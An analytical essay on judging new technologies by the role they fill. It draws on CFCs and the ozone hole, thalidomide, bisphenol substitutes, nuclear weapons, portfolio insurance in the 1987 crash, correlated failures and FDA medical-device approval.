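James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector that could find a few molecules of a gas among a trillion. In 1971 and 1972 he took it by ship to Antarctica and found CFCs in every sample. His estimate of the total in the atmosphere roughly matched an estimate of industry's releases by a chemist at Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, so almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

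Lovelock and two colleagues published the measurements in *Nature* in 1973 and remarked that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". A German profile, Reporter-Forum's *Ein kleiner Haufen Denker*, quotes his reasoning that a person could breathe or swallow most poisons at such concentrations indefinitely without harm. This is probably right about breathing CFCs. But it applies the refrigerant specification's toxicity test to the whole atmosphere, and that test has no bearing on chemistry 30 kilometres up. *The Discovery of Global Warming* adds that he did not want to stir up environmentalists. He later called the remark a "gratuitous blunder" in his autobiography, according to Powerbase's *James Lovelock*.

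Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had heard about Lovelock's figures and wondered where the gas would end up. He and Molina published their answer in June 1974. They estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the air and that, if production continued at the same rate, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. They also warned that, because the gas takes so long to climb, any damage would probably keep getting worse for some time after somebody first noticed it.

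Balloons collected stratospheric air in 1975, and the CFCs in it decreased with height much as Rowland and Molina had calculated. In *Significant scientific contributions by James Lovelock*, Lovelock says his own 1974 measurements had shown the same decline. But none of these measurements showed that ozone was disappearing. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone and a National Academy of Sciences forecast of a 6 to 7.5% ozone loss. However, manufacturers found new uses for CFCs in car air conditioning and in cleaning circuit boards.

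Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist at the British Antarctic Survey, thought the worry was overdone. For an open day, he compared recent ozone readings from the Halley research station with older ones, expecting to reassure visitors that they could keep their spray cans, as he recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Instead, he found that average October ozone over Halley had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that models at the time forecast only small changes for at least another decade. Those models described the air at 30° north, but people had often assumed they held for the whole planet.

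The severity of the loss surprised Rowland too. Clouds form in the ozone layer in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine into a form that attacks ozone when the sun returns in spring. He and Molina had been right about the danger, but they had greatly underestimated the loss over Antarctica because their calculations included only reactions between gases. They had acknowledged this limit in 1974, adding that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacted with particles in the stratosphere.

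In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs, and they later phased them out. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* announces a new assessment for the end of 2026, which may change those dates.

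### Thalidomide and the danger of overdose

Doctors in the 1950s commonly prescribed barbiturates for sleeplessness and anxiety, and the drugs' best-known danger was overdose. Too many tablets could stop a person's breathing, and people died this way by accident and by suicide. A safer sedative therefore mainly meant one that patients could survive overdosing on.

Thalidomide seemed to be a sedative that was safe even in overdose. The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, after its researchers had given mice enormous doses without finding one that reliably killed them. Distillers, which sold it in Britain, ran an advertisement showing a small child at a medicine cabinet with an open bottle, and told doctors that the child's life might depend on the drug's safety. The advertisement was largely right as far as overdose went.

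Doctors also gave thalidomide to pregnant women for sleep and morning sickness. It damages the embryo if the mother takes it between roughly three and five weeks after conception, when the limbs and many organs are forming. Children were born with shortened or missing arms and legs, and many had damaged ears, eyes or hearts. The usual estimate is more than 10,000 affected children worldwide, of whom about 40% died at birth or soon after. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of babies generally had any congenital abnormality. He was reporting his own experience, without a controlled comparison. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently come to suspect the drug, and Grünenthal had already withdrawn it in November.

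Andrews lists thalidomide as a failure of analogy, on the grounds that animals showed none of the effects that later appeared in people. This conflates two inferences, one from mice to people and the other from "safer than a barbiturate in overdose" to "safe". The second would be unsound even if mice were perfect stand-ins for human patients, since a test of how much of the drug kills an adult mouse doesn't measure harm to its unborn young. Using the drug for morning sickness made matters worse, because it was then given a second role based on tests suited to the first.

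The United States never approved the drug. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the application, and Andrews reports that none was satisfied with the data. The medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the American company for more. After reading a British doctor's letter about patients who had developed numb hands and feet, she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had no real evidence and withdrew the application in March 1962. It had by then given samples to more than a thousand doctors, and officials later counted 17 affected American children, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

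So a general refusal to accept weak evidence had protected most Americans before anyone had a test for this harm. Kelsey already knew something about drugs in pregnancy, though, because during the war she had studied how pregnant rabbits and their fetuses handle quinine.

In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendment, which required companies to show by well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to wait for the regulator's approval. Previously, an application took effect automatically unless the regulator objected in time. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug worked, would not have stopped thalidomide, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. Detailed American guidelines for testing drugs on pregnant animals followed in 1966, and regulators now expect such studies of new drugs. Most medical devices, however, still reach the American market by comparison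 with an earlier device.

### Could they have known?

People still argue about whether Grünenthal should have tested for fetal harm. When the company apologised in 2012, its chief executive said it had followed the scientific knowledge and industry standards of the time. This defence has some merit, because no regulator required such tests in the 1950s and many doctors believed that the placenta kept most drugs away from the fetus.

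*Suffer the Children* (1979), by the *Sunday Times* Insight team, argues, however, that leading drug companies were already running reproductive studies on animals. Scientists also had good reason to think that outside agents could deform an embryo. Norman Gregg had linked rubella in pregnancy to cataracts in babies in 1941, and in the early 1950s doctors who used the cancer drug aminopterin to end pregnancies saw malformed fetuses when it failed. Some firms therefore ran these tests, but not every sedative maker had to yet.

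It is less clear whether these tests would have caught thalidomide. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, mostly do not develop the limb defects even at high doses. A Distillers scientist found in 1962 that some breeds of rabbit do, but by then he knew what to look for. A company that had tested pregnant rats in 1956 might have noticed smaller litters and become suspicious, or it might have seen nothing and advertised the drug more confidently as safe in pregnancy. It seems that the makers could have foreseen this kind of harm and neglected to look for it, but looking might not have been enough to find it.

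CFCs were different at first, because Midgley could not have tested them for ozone damage in 1930. Scientists were already measuring ozone in the 1920s, but nobody could yet detect traces of CFC in open air, and nobody knew that chlorine might deplete the ozone layer. By 1973 people studying rockets could recognise the harm, but the makers of refrigerants had not looked for it. Rowland says that laboratories had by then measured the rates of the relevant reactions, and that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle earlier that year. The two men were studying the effects of chlorine from volcanoes and from the planned space shuttle's rockets.

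Chemical companies had shown some curiosity about the ecology of fluorocarbons. Andrews records that nineteen of them formed a panel on it in 1972, but industry had been making the gas for about forty years by then.

If the harm is known in some other role, an assessor can borrow the test from there, as a maker of sedatives could have borrowed from the study of rubella or of cancer drugs. If nobody yet knows of the harm, there is no test to borrow. An assessor can still look for conditions that would make an unknown harm hard to undo, such as a substance that builds up in the air and has no known way out, and arrange for somebody to keep measuring. In 1930, an assessor could have asked where CFCs would go without understanding ozone chemistry, and nobody would have known the answer. The Halley station had been recording ozone since 1956, long before anyone suspected CFCs, and without those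 records the ozone loss would have been much harder to recognise.

### When the advantage is also the danger

CFCs and thalidomide both took over their roles by passing safety tests that earlier refrigerants and sedatives had failed. For CFCs, the property that let them pass also caused the new harm. Freon was safe to breathe because it hardly reacted with anything, and it reached the stratosphere for the same reason.

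Thalidomide passed its safety tests because overdoses rarely killed. It harms embryos by attaching to a protein called cereblon, which Japanese researchers identified in 2010, and this causes cells to destroy other proteins that development depends on. There is no evidence that the same mechanism makes overdoses survivable. A chemist might in principle have found a sedative that was rarely fatal in overdose and did not harm embryos, whereas a CFC that kept all of Midgley's stability could not have broken down harmlessly in the lower air.

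The stronger pattern is therefore worth checking for but not worth assuming. One way to check is to take whatever the seller presents as the safety advantage, and ask what else that property does once the product is in a different place, or in a different body, or has been around for a few decades. For a gas that never breaks down, the question is obvious as soon as someone puts it. For a drug that doesn't kill in overdose, the same question leads nowhere in particular, and the assessor has to find the danger to the fetus by asking who else the drug reaches. (Both cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often newcomers do this.)

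### Regrettable substitution

Chemists call replacing a harmful substance with another that turns out to be harmful too *regrettable substitution*. Refrigerants provided another example after 1987. Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, contain no chlorine and so passed the new test for ozone damage, but they are potent greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. Many new household refrigerators use isobutane, which does little harm to the climate but burns readily, so manufacturers use only a small amount. Flammability, the oldest test on the list, still matters, but engineers have decided that they can manage a small fire risk better than a gas that persists in the air.

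The best-known recent case is bisphenol A, or BPA. Manufacturers have used it in hard plastic bottles, in the linings of food cans and on till receipts, where it reacts with a dye to turn the heated paper black. It also mimics the hormone oestrogen. This was known well before BPA became common in plastics, because the British chemist Charles Dodds had tested it as a synthetic oestrogen in the 1930s. As public concern grew and governments began to restrict BPA around 2010, many manufacturers switched to its close relatives bisphenol S and bisphenol F, which let them truthfully label their products "BPA-free".

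In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies, most of them done on cells, of the two substitutes, bisphenol F and bisphenol S. On average, bisphenol F was about as potent as BPA at mimicking oestrogen (1.07 times), and bisphenol S was about a third as potent (0.32 times). The results varied widely between studies, and a reaction in a dish does not establish harm in people. Even so, the European Chemicals Agency listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern in 2023 because of its effects on reproduction and hormones.

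Experts still disagree about how dangerous BPA itself is at ordinary doses. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times lower than its previous limit. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with the method and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the new one. If the German figure is closer to the truth, BPA is less dangerous than its reputation suggests, and its replacements may be too.

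Bisphenol S is suspected of the same harm that made people give up BPA, whereas Freon caused a harm that no earlier refrigerant had caused on any scale. A role-based analogy would therefore have worked well for bisphenol S, since anyone who asked whether a similar molecule doing the same job might carry the same risk would have tested it. But manufacturers only had to show that their products contained no BPA. The European Union partly closed this gap with rules that took effect in January 2025, which ban BPA in most materials that touch food and also cover other bisphenols that regulators have classified as hazardous.

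Joel Tickner and colleagues proposed a broader remedy in *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (2015). They want assessors to ask what a chemical is for, at three levels, before looking for another chemical to replace it. Till receipts are one of their examples. At the first level, BPA develops a dye, and the natural replacement is another developer, quite possibly another bisphenol. At the second, the purpose is to print on paper, which a different kind of printer could do without a developer. At the third, the purpose is to give the customer a record of the purchase, which the shop could send by email.

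Defining the role more broadly makes it easier to avoid a whole family of similar chemicals, and it lets people who don't make chemicals offer solutions. It can't replace the list of tests, though, because each broader definition brings in alternatives that cause less familiar harms. An emailed receipt keeps bisphenol off people's fingers, but it gives the shop the customer's email address and a record of what they bought. A toxicologist comparing developers for thermal paper would have had no reason to check for that.

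## Checking what the new technology can do that earlier ones could not

After listing the role's safety tests, an assessor knows which harms people have looked for before. The third step is to ask what the new technology can do that earlier ones in the role could not. Often the difference is one of degree, such as affecting more people, acting faster or having longer-lasting effects. A difference of degree is important if it is large enough that the usual response to problems in this role would no longer work. People tend to dismiss such differences because everything new differs a little from what came before.

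The usual remedies for harm, such as returns of faulty goods, fire engines lent by neighbouring towns and court-ordered compensation, work up to a point and then fail, sometimes abruptly. A fire brigade that can fight three house fires at once has nobody to send to a fourth. It is therefore more useful to ask at what point the usual remedy stops working, and whether the new technology can reach that point, than to ask how much larger the technology is than earlier ones.

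| Property | What to ask | When the usual remedy stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much harm can one use or one failure do? | The victims outnumber the rescuers, or the losses exceed the money set aside |
| Speed | How soon does the harm follow the fault? | The harm is complete before anybody can step in |
| Reach | How far from the user can the harm occur? | The victims live beyond any warning, evacuation or court |
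| Persistence | How long does the harm, or its source, last? | It outlasts whoever was responsible for dealing with it |
| Self-propagation | Can it spread without anybody using it again? | Stopping its use no longer stops the harm |
| Reversibility | Can people undo the harm? | No repair exists at any price |
| Dependence between units | Can one cause make many units fail together? | The spare units and the helpers fail too |

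CFCs reached farther and lasted longer than older refrigerants. A family with a leaking ammonia refrigerator could open the windows and leave, but there was no such remedy for a gas in the stratosphere. Fewer technologies propagate themselves, and those that do can keep spreading after people stop using them. In 1935 sugar researchers in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop, which people otherwise controlled with pesticides. A farmer can stop spraying a pesticide, but the toads kept breeding. They did little to control the beetles, and their descendants, which poison many of the animals that eat them, have spread across northern Australia.

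### Nuclear weapons as larger bombs

When Harry Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945, he expressed the difference between the new bomb and an old one as a number. He said the new bomb had more than two thousand times the blast power of the British Grand Slam, the largest bomb yet used in war.

| Explosion | Energy, in tons of TNT (approximate) | Multiple of Grand Slam |
|---|---|---|
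| Grand Slam, 1945 | 6.5 | 1 |
| MOAB, a large American conventional bomb of 2003 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 15,000 | 2,300 |
| Baker test, 1946 | 23,000 | 3,500 |
| Castle Bravo test, 1954 | 15,000,000 | 2,300,000 |

The comparison worked fairly well for the kinds of damage that air forces were used to counting. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that 220 B-29 bombers carrying ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Nearly 300 B-29s had burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945, killing some 80,000 to 100,000 people. The reach of a blast also grows more slowly than the table suggests. The distance at which an explosion can knock down a given building increases with the cube root of its energy, so Bravo, with a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, could flatten houses about ten times as far away.

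Some people rejected the comparison before the first bomb exploded. In June 1945 seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, argued in a report to the Secretary of War that scientists had usually found some protection against new weapons but could promise none against the atomic bomb, so protection would have to come from agreements between nations. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan.

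Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, explained in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) why air defence would fail against atomic bombs. In the Second World War, defenders didn't have to stop every bomber. If they shot down one in ten on each raid, an attacker would lose about 65% of its fleet in ten raids (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and few air forces could bear that. But such a defence works only if the attacker has to return repeatedly. Brodie's example was 28 August 1944, when British defences destroyed 97 of 101 German flying bombs and the other four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, he wrote, the surviving Londoners would not have thought the record good. He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces would have to change from winning wars to averting them.

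Many officials kept the old comparison. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), US Navy leaders in 1945 believed that ships were "not excessively vulnerable to atomic attack" and that warship design could adapt. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that the United States would treat nuclear weapons as no less available in a war than other munitions. In 1955 he told reporters he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". He was speaking during a confrontation with China over islands near Taiwan and may have wanted Beijing to hear it. No president since Truman has ordered a nuclear attack, so officials may have been more cautious about these weapons than their language implied.

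### Ships that floated but could not be used

The Navy tested its belief at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. The organisers said, in a statement quoted by the National Park Service, that they mainly wanted to learn which ships and formations would best survive atomic attack. A navy would ask the same about any bomb. The first test, an explosion in the air, had the usual sort of result, sinking five of more than ninety target ships and damaging some forty others.

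For the second test, Baker, the task force hung a 23-kiloton bomb 90 feet under water in a lagoon 180 feet deep, according to the data sheet *Operation Crossroads*. The explosion threw up about a million tons of water, which drenched the fleet in radioactive spray and mist. Nine ships eventually sank. Most of the others were still afloat and had survived by a navy's ordinary standards, but the military's evaluation board called the contaminated ships "radioactive stoves" that would have killed everyone aboard. All the pigs that scientists had placed on the target ships died within a month.

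A navy normally sends a crew to clean and repair a damaged ship that still floats, and the task force did the same. Stafford Warren, its radiation safety adviser, warned that nobody could clean the ships quickly without seriously exposing the crews to radiation. Admiral William Blandy and his officers were slow to accept this because, as the National Security Archive explains, they didn't grasp that a spotless deck could still be dangerous. Blandy halted the work on 10 August, after it had exposed many people. Crews sailed a dozen lightly contaminated ships home, but the Navy eventually sank most of the rest.

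Specialists had predicted much of this. A group leader at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had warned that water near a surface explosion would be a "witch's brew". According to IEER's *Irradiation of Personnel During Operation Crossroads*, a critical review of the tests, the task force's own radiation safety section expected extremely serious conditions if the column of water rose no higher than 10,000 feet. The cloud reached 7,600 feet. Despite these warnings, the intensity of the contamination surprised the people in charge.

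By 1947 the evaluation board no longer thought of the atomic bomb as just a larger bomb. It wrote in its final report that atomic and other weapons of mass destruction made it "quite possible to depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". The government kept the report secret until 1975.

### Fallout from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini. Its designers had expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the reaction. The explosion pulverised coral and carried it up with the bomb's radioactive debris, and the wind blew the mixture east.

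Ash fell for hours on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 150 kilometres from the explosion. The Navy had evacuated the islanders for the much smaller tests of 1946, but this time nobody evacuated them until about two days after the explosion. Many vomited, lost hair and developed burns, and some later had thyroid tumours. The fallout exposed about 240 Marshall Islanders in all, along with 28 American servicemen at a weather station and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

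A year later the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, announced that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles (18,000 square kilometres) so heavily that people there might have needed prompt evacuation or shelter to survive. If the blast could wreck ordinary houses out to about 15 kilometres, it covered some 700 square kilometres, so the area of dangerous fallout was roughly 25 times as large. The higher yield made the contamination worse, but even at the predicted 6 megatons, a danger zone based on the blast would have been far too small. Ordinary bombs also leave no comparable contamination behind. An attempt to resettle Bikini failed in the 1970s because officials had underestimated how much contaminated coconut the islanders would eat.

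### Smoke from burning cities

For almost four decades after Hiroshima, hardly anybody considered what nuclear war might do to the climate. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke the fires would produce. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the calculations that made "nuclear winter" famous. They reasoned that soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that normally washes it out and would block sunlight. They estimated that after a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

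An early model of nuclear winter treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or seasons. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986, they found much milder cooling, nicknamed "nuclear autumn", though it could still damage crops. In 1991 Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and critics took this as evidence against nuclear winter, although oil-well fires differ from burning cities.

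Later models have revived the more severe forecasts. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* calls a 2019 study by Joshua Coupe and colleagues a replay of the 1983 study with modern climate models. Coupe's team assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and two different models then gave summer temperatures below freezing across much of the northern hemisphere. Their agreement supports the climate physics, but both models started from the same amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had simulated the fires themselves for a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the planet much. Other researchers replied that the simulated district contained too little to burn. The dispute is therefore largely about how much soot would be produced and how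 high it would rise.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, didn't settle this. The committee ran no models of its own, and its instructions excluded fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond, and it warned that uncertainty accumulates at each step. For example, a forecast might multiply four quantities: the area burned, the fuel in it, the soot per tonne of fuel and the share of soot that rises high enough. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be sixteen times too high or too low. The committee also cautioned that old city fires may be a poor guide to modern ones, because building materials have changed.

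*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. The National Academies want research groups to run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. Suggested starting points include wars of 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that panel members also urged less focus on extreme cases and more on the whole range of outcomes. This is sensible advice for modellers, particularly since some older studies assumed arsenals that no longer exist, but anyone asking whether a technology could cause a catastrophe still needs to know about the extremes. On present evidence, severe cooling after a large nuclear war is a serious possibility, though nobody can yet say with much confidence how likely it is.

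Radiation was new to bombing, and several physicists warned about it from first principles. Smoke was already familiar, because air forces had burned cities throughout the Second World War. Researchers who have looked for cooling from the fires of 1945 have found none that they could clearly separate from ordinary variation. An assessor going through the record of earlier bombs would therefore have found no climatic harm, even though the process that might cause it was already at work. Survivors of the raids on Hamburg and Tokyo could also get food from places that hadn't burned, but if harvests failed across a hemisphere, most places would have little to send.

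### Insurance that works by selling

Reach and persistence are fairly easy to see by examining one bomb, but dependence between units is harder to spot because each unit may work as its maker promised until many have to work at once. Portfolio insurance, a way of protecting large shareholdings, failed like this in October 1987.

Portfolio insurance began with a role-based analogy. According to the South China Morning Post, Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, was lying awake in 1976 wondering how to insure a portfolio when he realised that a put option works like an insurance policy. A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price on or before a certain date. An investor who owns shares worth $250 and a put at $250 will have at least $250 on that date, minus the cost of the put. If the shares rise, the investor lets the put lapse and keeps the gain.

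The options on sale in the 1980s lasted nine months at most and came in only a few fixed prices, so pension funds mostly imitated a put by trading. The method, as Abken, in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, explains it, relies on an equation from option pricing theory:

S + P = S × N₁ + K × D × N₂

On the left are the share index (S) and a put on it (P). On the right is a mixture of the index and government bills with the same value. K is the guaranteed minimum, or floor, and D converts a sum due on the final date into today's money. N₁ and N₂ are numbers between 0 and 1. Traders call N₁ *delta*, and it gives the fraction of a unit of the index to hold. A fund then follows a rule:

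1. Choose the floor and the final date.
2. Calculate delta from the current index, the floor, the time left, the interest rate and an estimate of how much prices fluctuate.
3. Hold that fraction of the index and put the rest of the money into bills.
4. Recalculate as prices change. When the index falls, delta falls, so sell shares and buy bills. When the index rises, do the reverse.

By the final date, the fund holds only shares if the index is above the floor and only bills if it isn't. Abken applied the rule to real prices from September 1986, recalculating once a day and ignoring trading costs.

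| Date | Uninsured portfolio | Delta | Insured portfolio | Of which in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 250.08 | 0.278 | 250.08 | 66.60 |
| 4 September | 253.86 | 0.377 | 250.90 | 91.58 |
| 10 September | 247.23 | 0.204 | 249.39 | 48.13 |
| 11 September | 235.38 | 0.119 | 247.50 | 26.69 |

On 11 September the index fell by 4.8%, and the fund's holding of shares shrank by 45%. Falling prices account for only about $2 of that reduction, and the fund had to sell the other $19 or so. The insurance worked, since the insured portfolio had lost 1% since 3 September and the uninsured one 5.9%. But this calculation was for one small fund, which could always sell at the closing price because its own selling didn't affect that price.

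In practice, most funds kept their shares and sold index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the index falls. This was cheaper and faster than selling shares, but the funds still had to sell more as the market fell.

### Who pays the claim

Jacobs (2004), in *Risk Avoidance and Market Fragility*, explains why portfolio insurance should not have been called insurance. Houses almost never all burn at once, so a fire insurer can pay for the one that burns with premiums from the rest. This requires losses to be largely independent. A fall in the stock market hits every policyholder on the same day, leaving no unaffected policyholders whose premiums could cover the losses. In Jacobs's terms, portfolio insurance shifts risk onto somebody else rather than sharing it among its customers as fire insurance does.

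With portfolio insurance, the risk passed to whoever bought the shares or futures that the insured fund was selling. A single fund could count on finding a buyer. But if many funds followed the same rule, they would all sell when prices fell, which could push prices lower and make them sell again. Fire insurance has no such loop, because a claim on one house doesn't make a fire in another more likely.

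Protection also encouraged people to take more risk. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, found that pension funds adopting the strategy typically bought more shares in the rising market because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

### October 1987

Portfolio insurance grew more than fourfold during 1987, and by October it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. In the week of 12 October, bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started a fall that reached about 10% by Friday's close. Portfolio insurance typically required a fund to sell more than 20% of its shares after a fall of that size, and 20% of $60 billion is $12 billion. The insured funds had sold less than $4 billion, so at least $8 billion of selling was overdue before trading began on Monday. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists, the dealers responsible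 for keeping trading orderly, could afford to buy $3 billion at most. One fund's adviser told it over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares. Other traders could anticipate these sales, and some sold first.

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth $4 billion, more than 40% of the volume excluding market makers' trades. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares. These sales were still a small fraction of what their formulas required. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms concluded that these investors had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", mistaking the market's ability to absorb limited selling for an ability to absorb all of theirs.

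The insurance did not clearly fail its own customers. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported the next day that even people who sold it admitted it had not protected clients as expected. Mark Rubinstein, who had helped to invent it, wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988) that most programmes had met their minimum returns, although many had performed worse than expected. He conceded that the crash had undermined two conditions the method depended on, cheap trading and prices that move without jumping. Given his interest in the method, he may have chosen a generous standard, but his claim is compatible with the sellers' admission, because a fund can stay above its minimum and still do much worse than its managers had planned.

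The *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), by staff of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, raises a serious objection to blaming portfolio insurance for the crash. Foreign markets also had record falls, and most of them had little or no portfolio insurance. The insurers' heaviest selling on Monday did not coincide with the weakest moments in futures prices. One mutual fund group, which wasn't following a hedging rule, accounted for about a third of all share trading in the first half hour. If a temporary surge in selling had pushed prices below their proper level, they should have recovered when it stopped, but a week later the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close. The staff attributed the crash to "a massive change in investors' perceptions".

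*Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* attributes 12 to 24% of the selling in the main futures contract around October 19 to portfolio insurance. The Brady Commission's figure of 40% is higher partly because it leaves out market makers.

The foreign falls are the strongest part of this objection, though not a decisive one. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, but that followed three days of heavy losses in the United States, and foreign markets tended to follow American ones. The lack of a recovery has another possible explanation. *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) models a market in which traders don't know how much buying comes from portfolio insurers. While the market rises, they mistake mechanical buying for a sign that somebody has good news, and prices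 climb too high. When they discover how much of it was mechanical, prices fall and have no reason to recover. This is only a model, but it shows that the lack of a recovery doesn't rule out portfolio insurance as a cause.

Portfolio insurance probably made Monday's crash worse but wasn't its only cause. However much worse it made the crash, the word "insurance" was a problem, because the insured funds all needed buyers at the same moment, and a fund manager who compared the product with a fire policy would have had no reason to ask how many other funds had bought it.

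### Equal averages, different worst cases

A simple calculation can explain the difference between a fire policy and portfolio insurance. Suppose a company owns 1,000 machines, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the failures are related.

Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the number that fail will usually be between 4 and 16. The chance of 30 or more failures is less than one in a million, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Now suppose instead that the machines fail only through one shared fault, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year and stops all of them when it does. On average, all 1,000 will then fail in one year out of 100, and none will fail in the other 99. Engineers call this a *common-cause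 failure*.

Suppose the company's workshop can repair 50 machines in time to prevent serious losses. If the machines fail independently, the workshop will almost never fall behind. With the shared fault, there is a 1% chance each year that 950 machines go unrepaired, which raises the expected number of unrepaired machines from roughly zero to 9.5 a year. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but the shared fault causes nearly all of the lasting damage.

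Real machines usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Let each unit have variance σ², and let every pair have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent units and 1 for units that always fail together. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and turning the total into an average means dividing by n²:

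Variance of the average = σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change. Adding units therefore removes the risk that belongs to each one separately and leaves the risk they share, so an insurer with a million correlated policies is hardly safer than one with a thousand. For the company's machines, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which gives these figures:

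| Correlation between any two machines | Expected failures | Standard deviation of failures | Number of independent machines with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, owning many machines protects the company only about as much as owning ten independent ones would.

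The correlation alone doesn't determine the chance that everything fails. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fault that stops every machine, and the machines otherwise fail independently, the correlation is about 0.1. But the correlation can also be 0.1 because every machine is somewhat more likely to break in hotter years, and then the chance of losing all 1,000 can be far below one in a billion. An assessor therefore has to find out what the units have in common, such as a supplier, a power line, a trading rule or, for copies of one AI model, the model itself.

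People usually compare averages when a new technology takes over a role. A buyer asks whether the new machine breaks down less often than the old one, or makes fewer mistakes than the clerk. A fleet with a shared fault would do very well in this comparison, since it would probably run for its first ten years without a failure (0.99¹⁰ is about 90%), while a fleet of independent machines would have had about a hundred. Portfolio insurance, too, had worked on paper through the sharp fall of September 1986, when far fewer funds were using it. A new technology can match or beat the average performance of what it replaces and still have a far worse worst case, and testing one unit at a time will not show the difference.

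## How comparison by intended use has performed in medical device approval

To learn how often judging a new technology by its role leads to mistakes, we need more than famous failures such as Freon and thalidomide. We need an institution that routinely compares new products with existing ones under fixed rules and records what happens afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this for medical devices since 1976. It lets most new devices onto the market because they resemble one already there, and it publishes both its decisions and the recalls that follow.

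### The legal test

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. The maker of a Class III device normally needs *premarket approval*, which requires reasonable assurance, usually from a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review take the easier 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Their makers only have to show "substantial equivalence" to a *predicate device*, one already legally on the market. Shapiro, who defends this system in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, writes that 98% of the devices that need review take this route.

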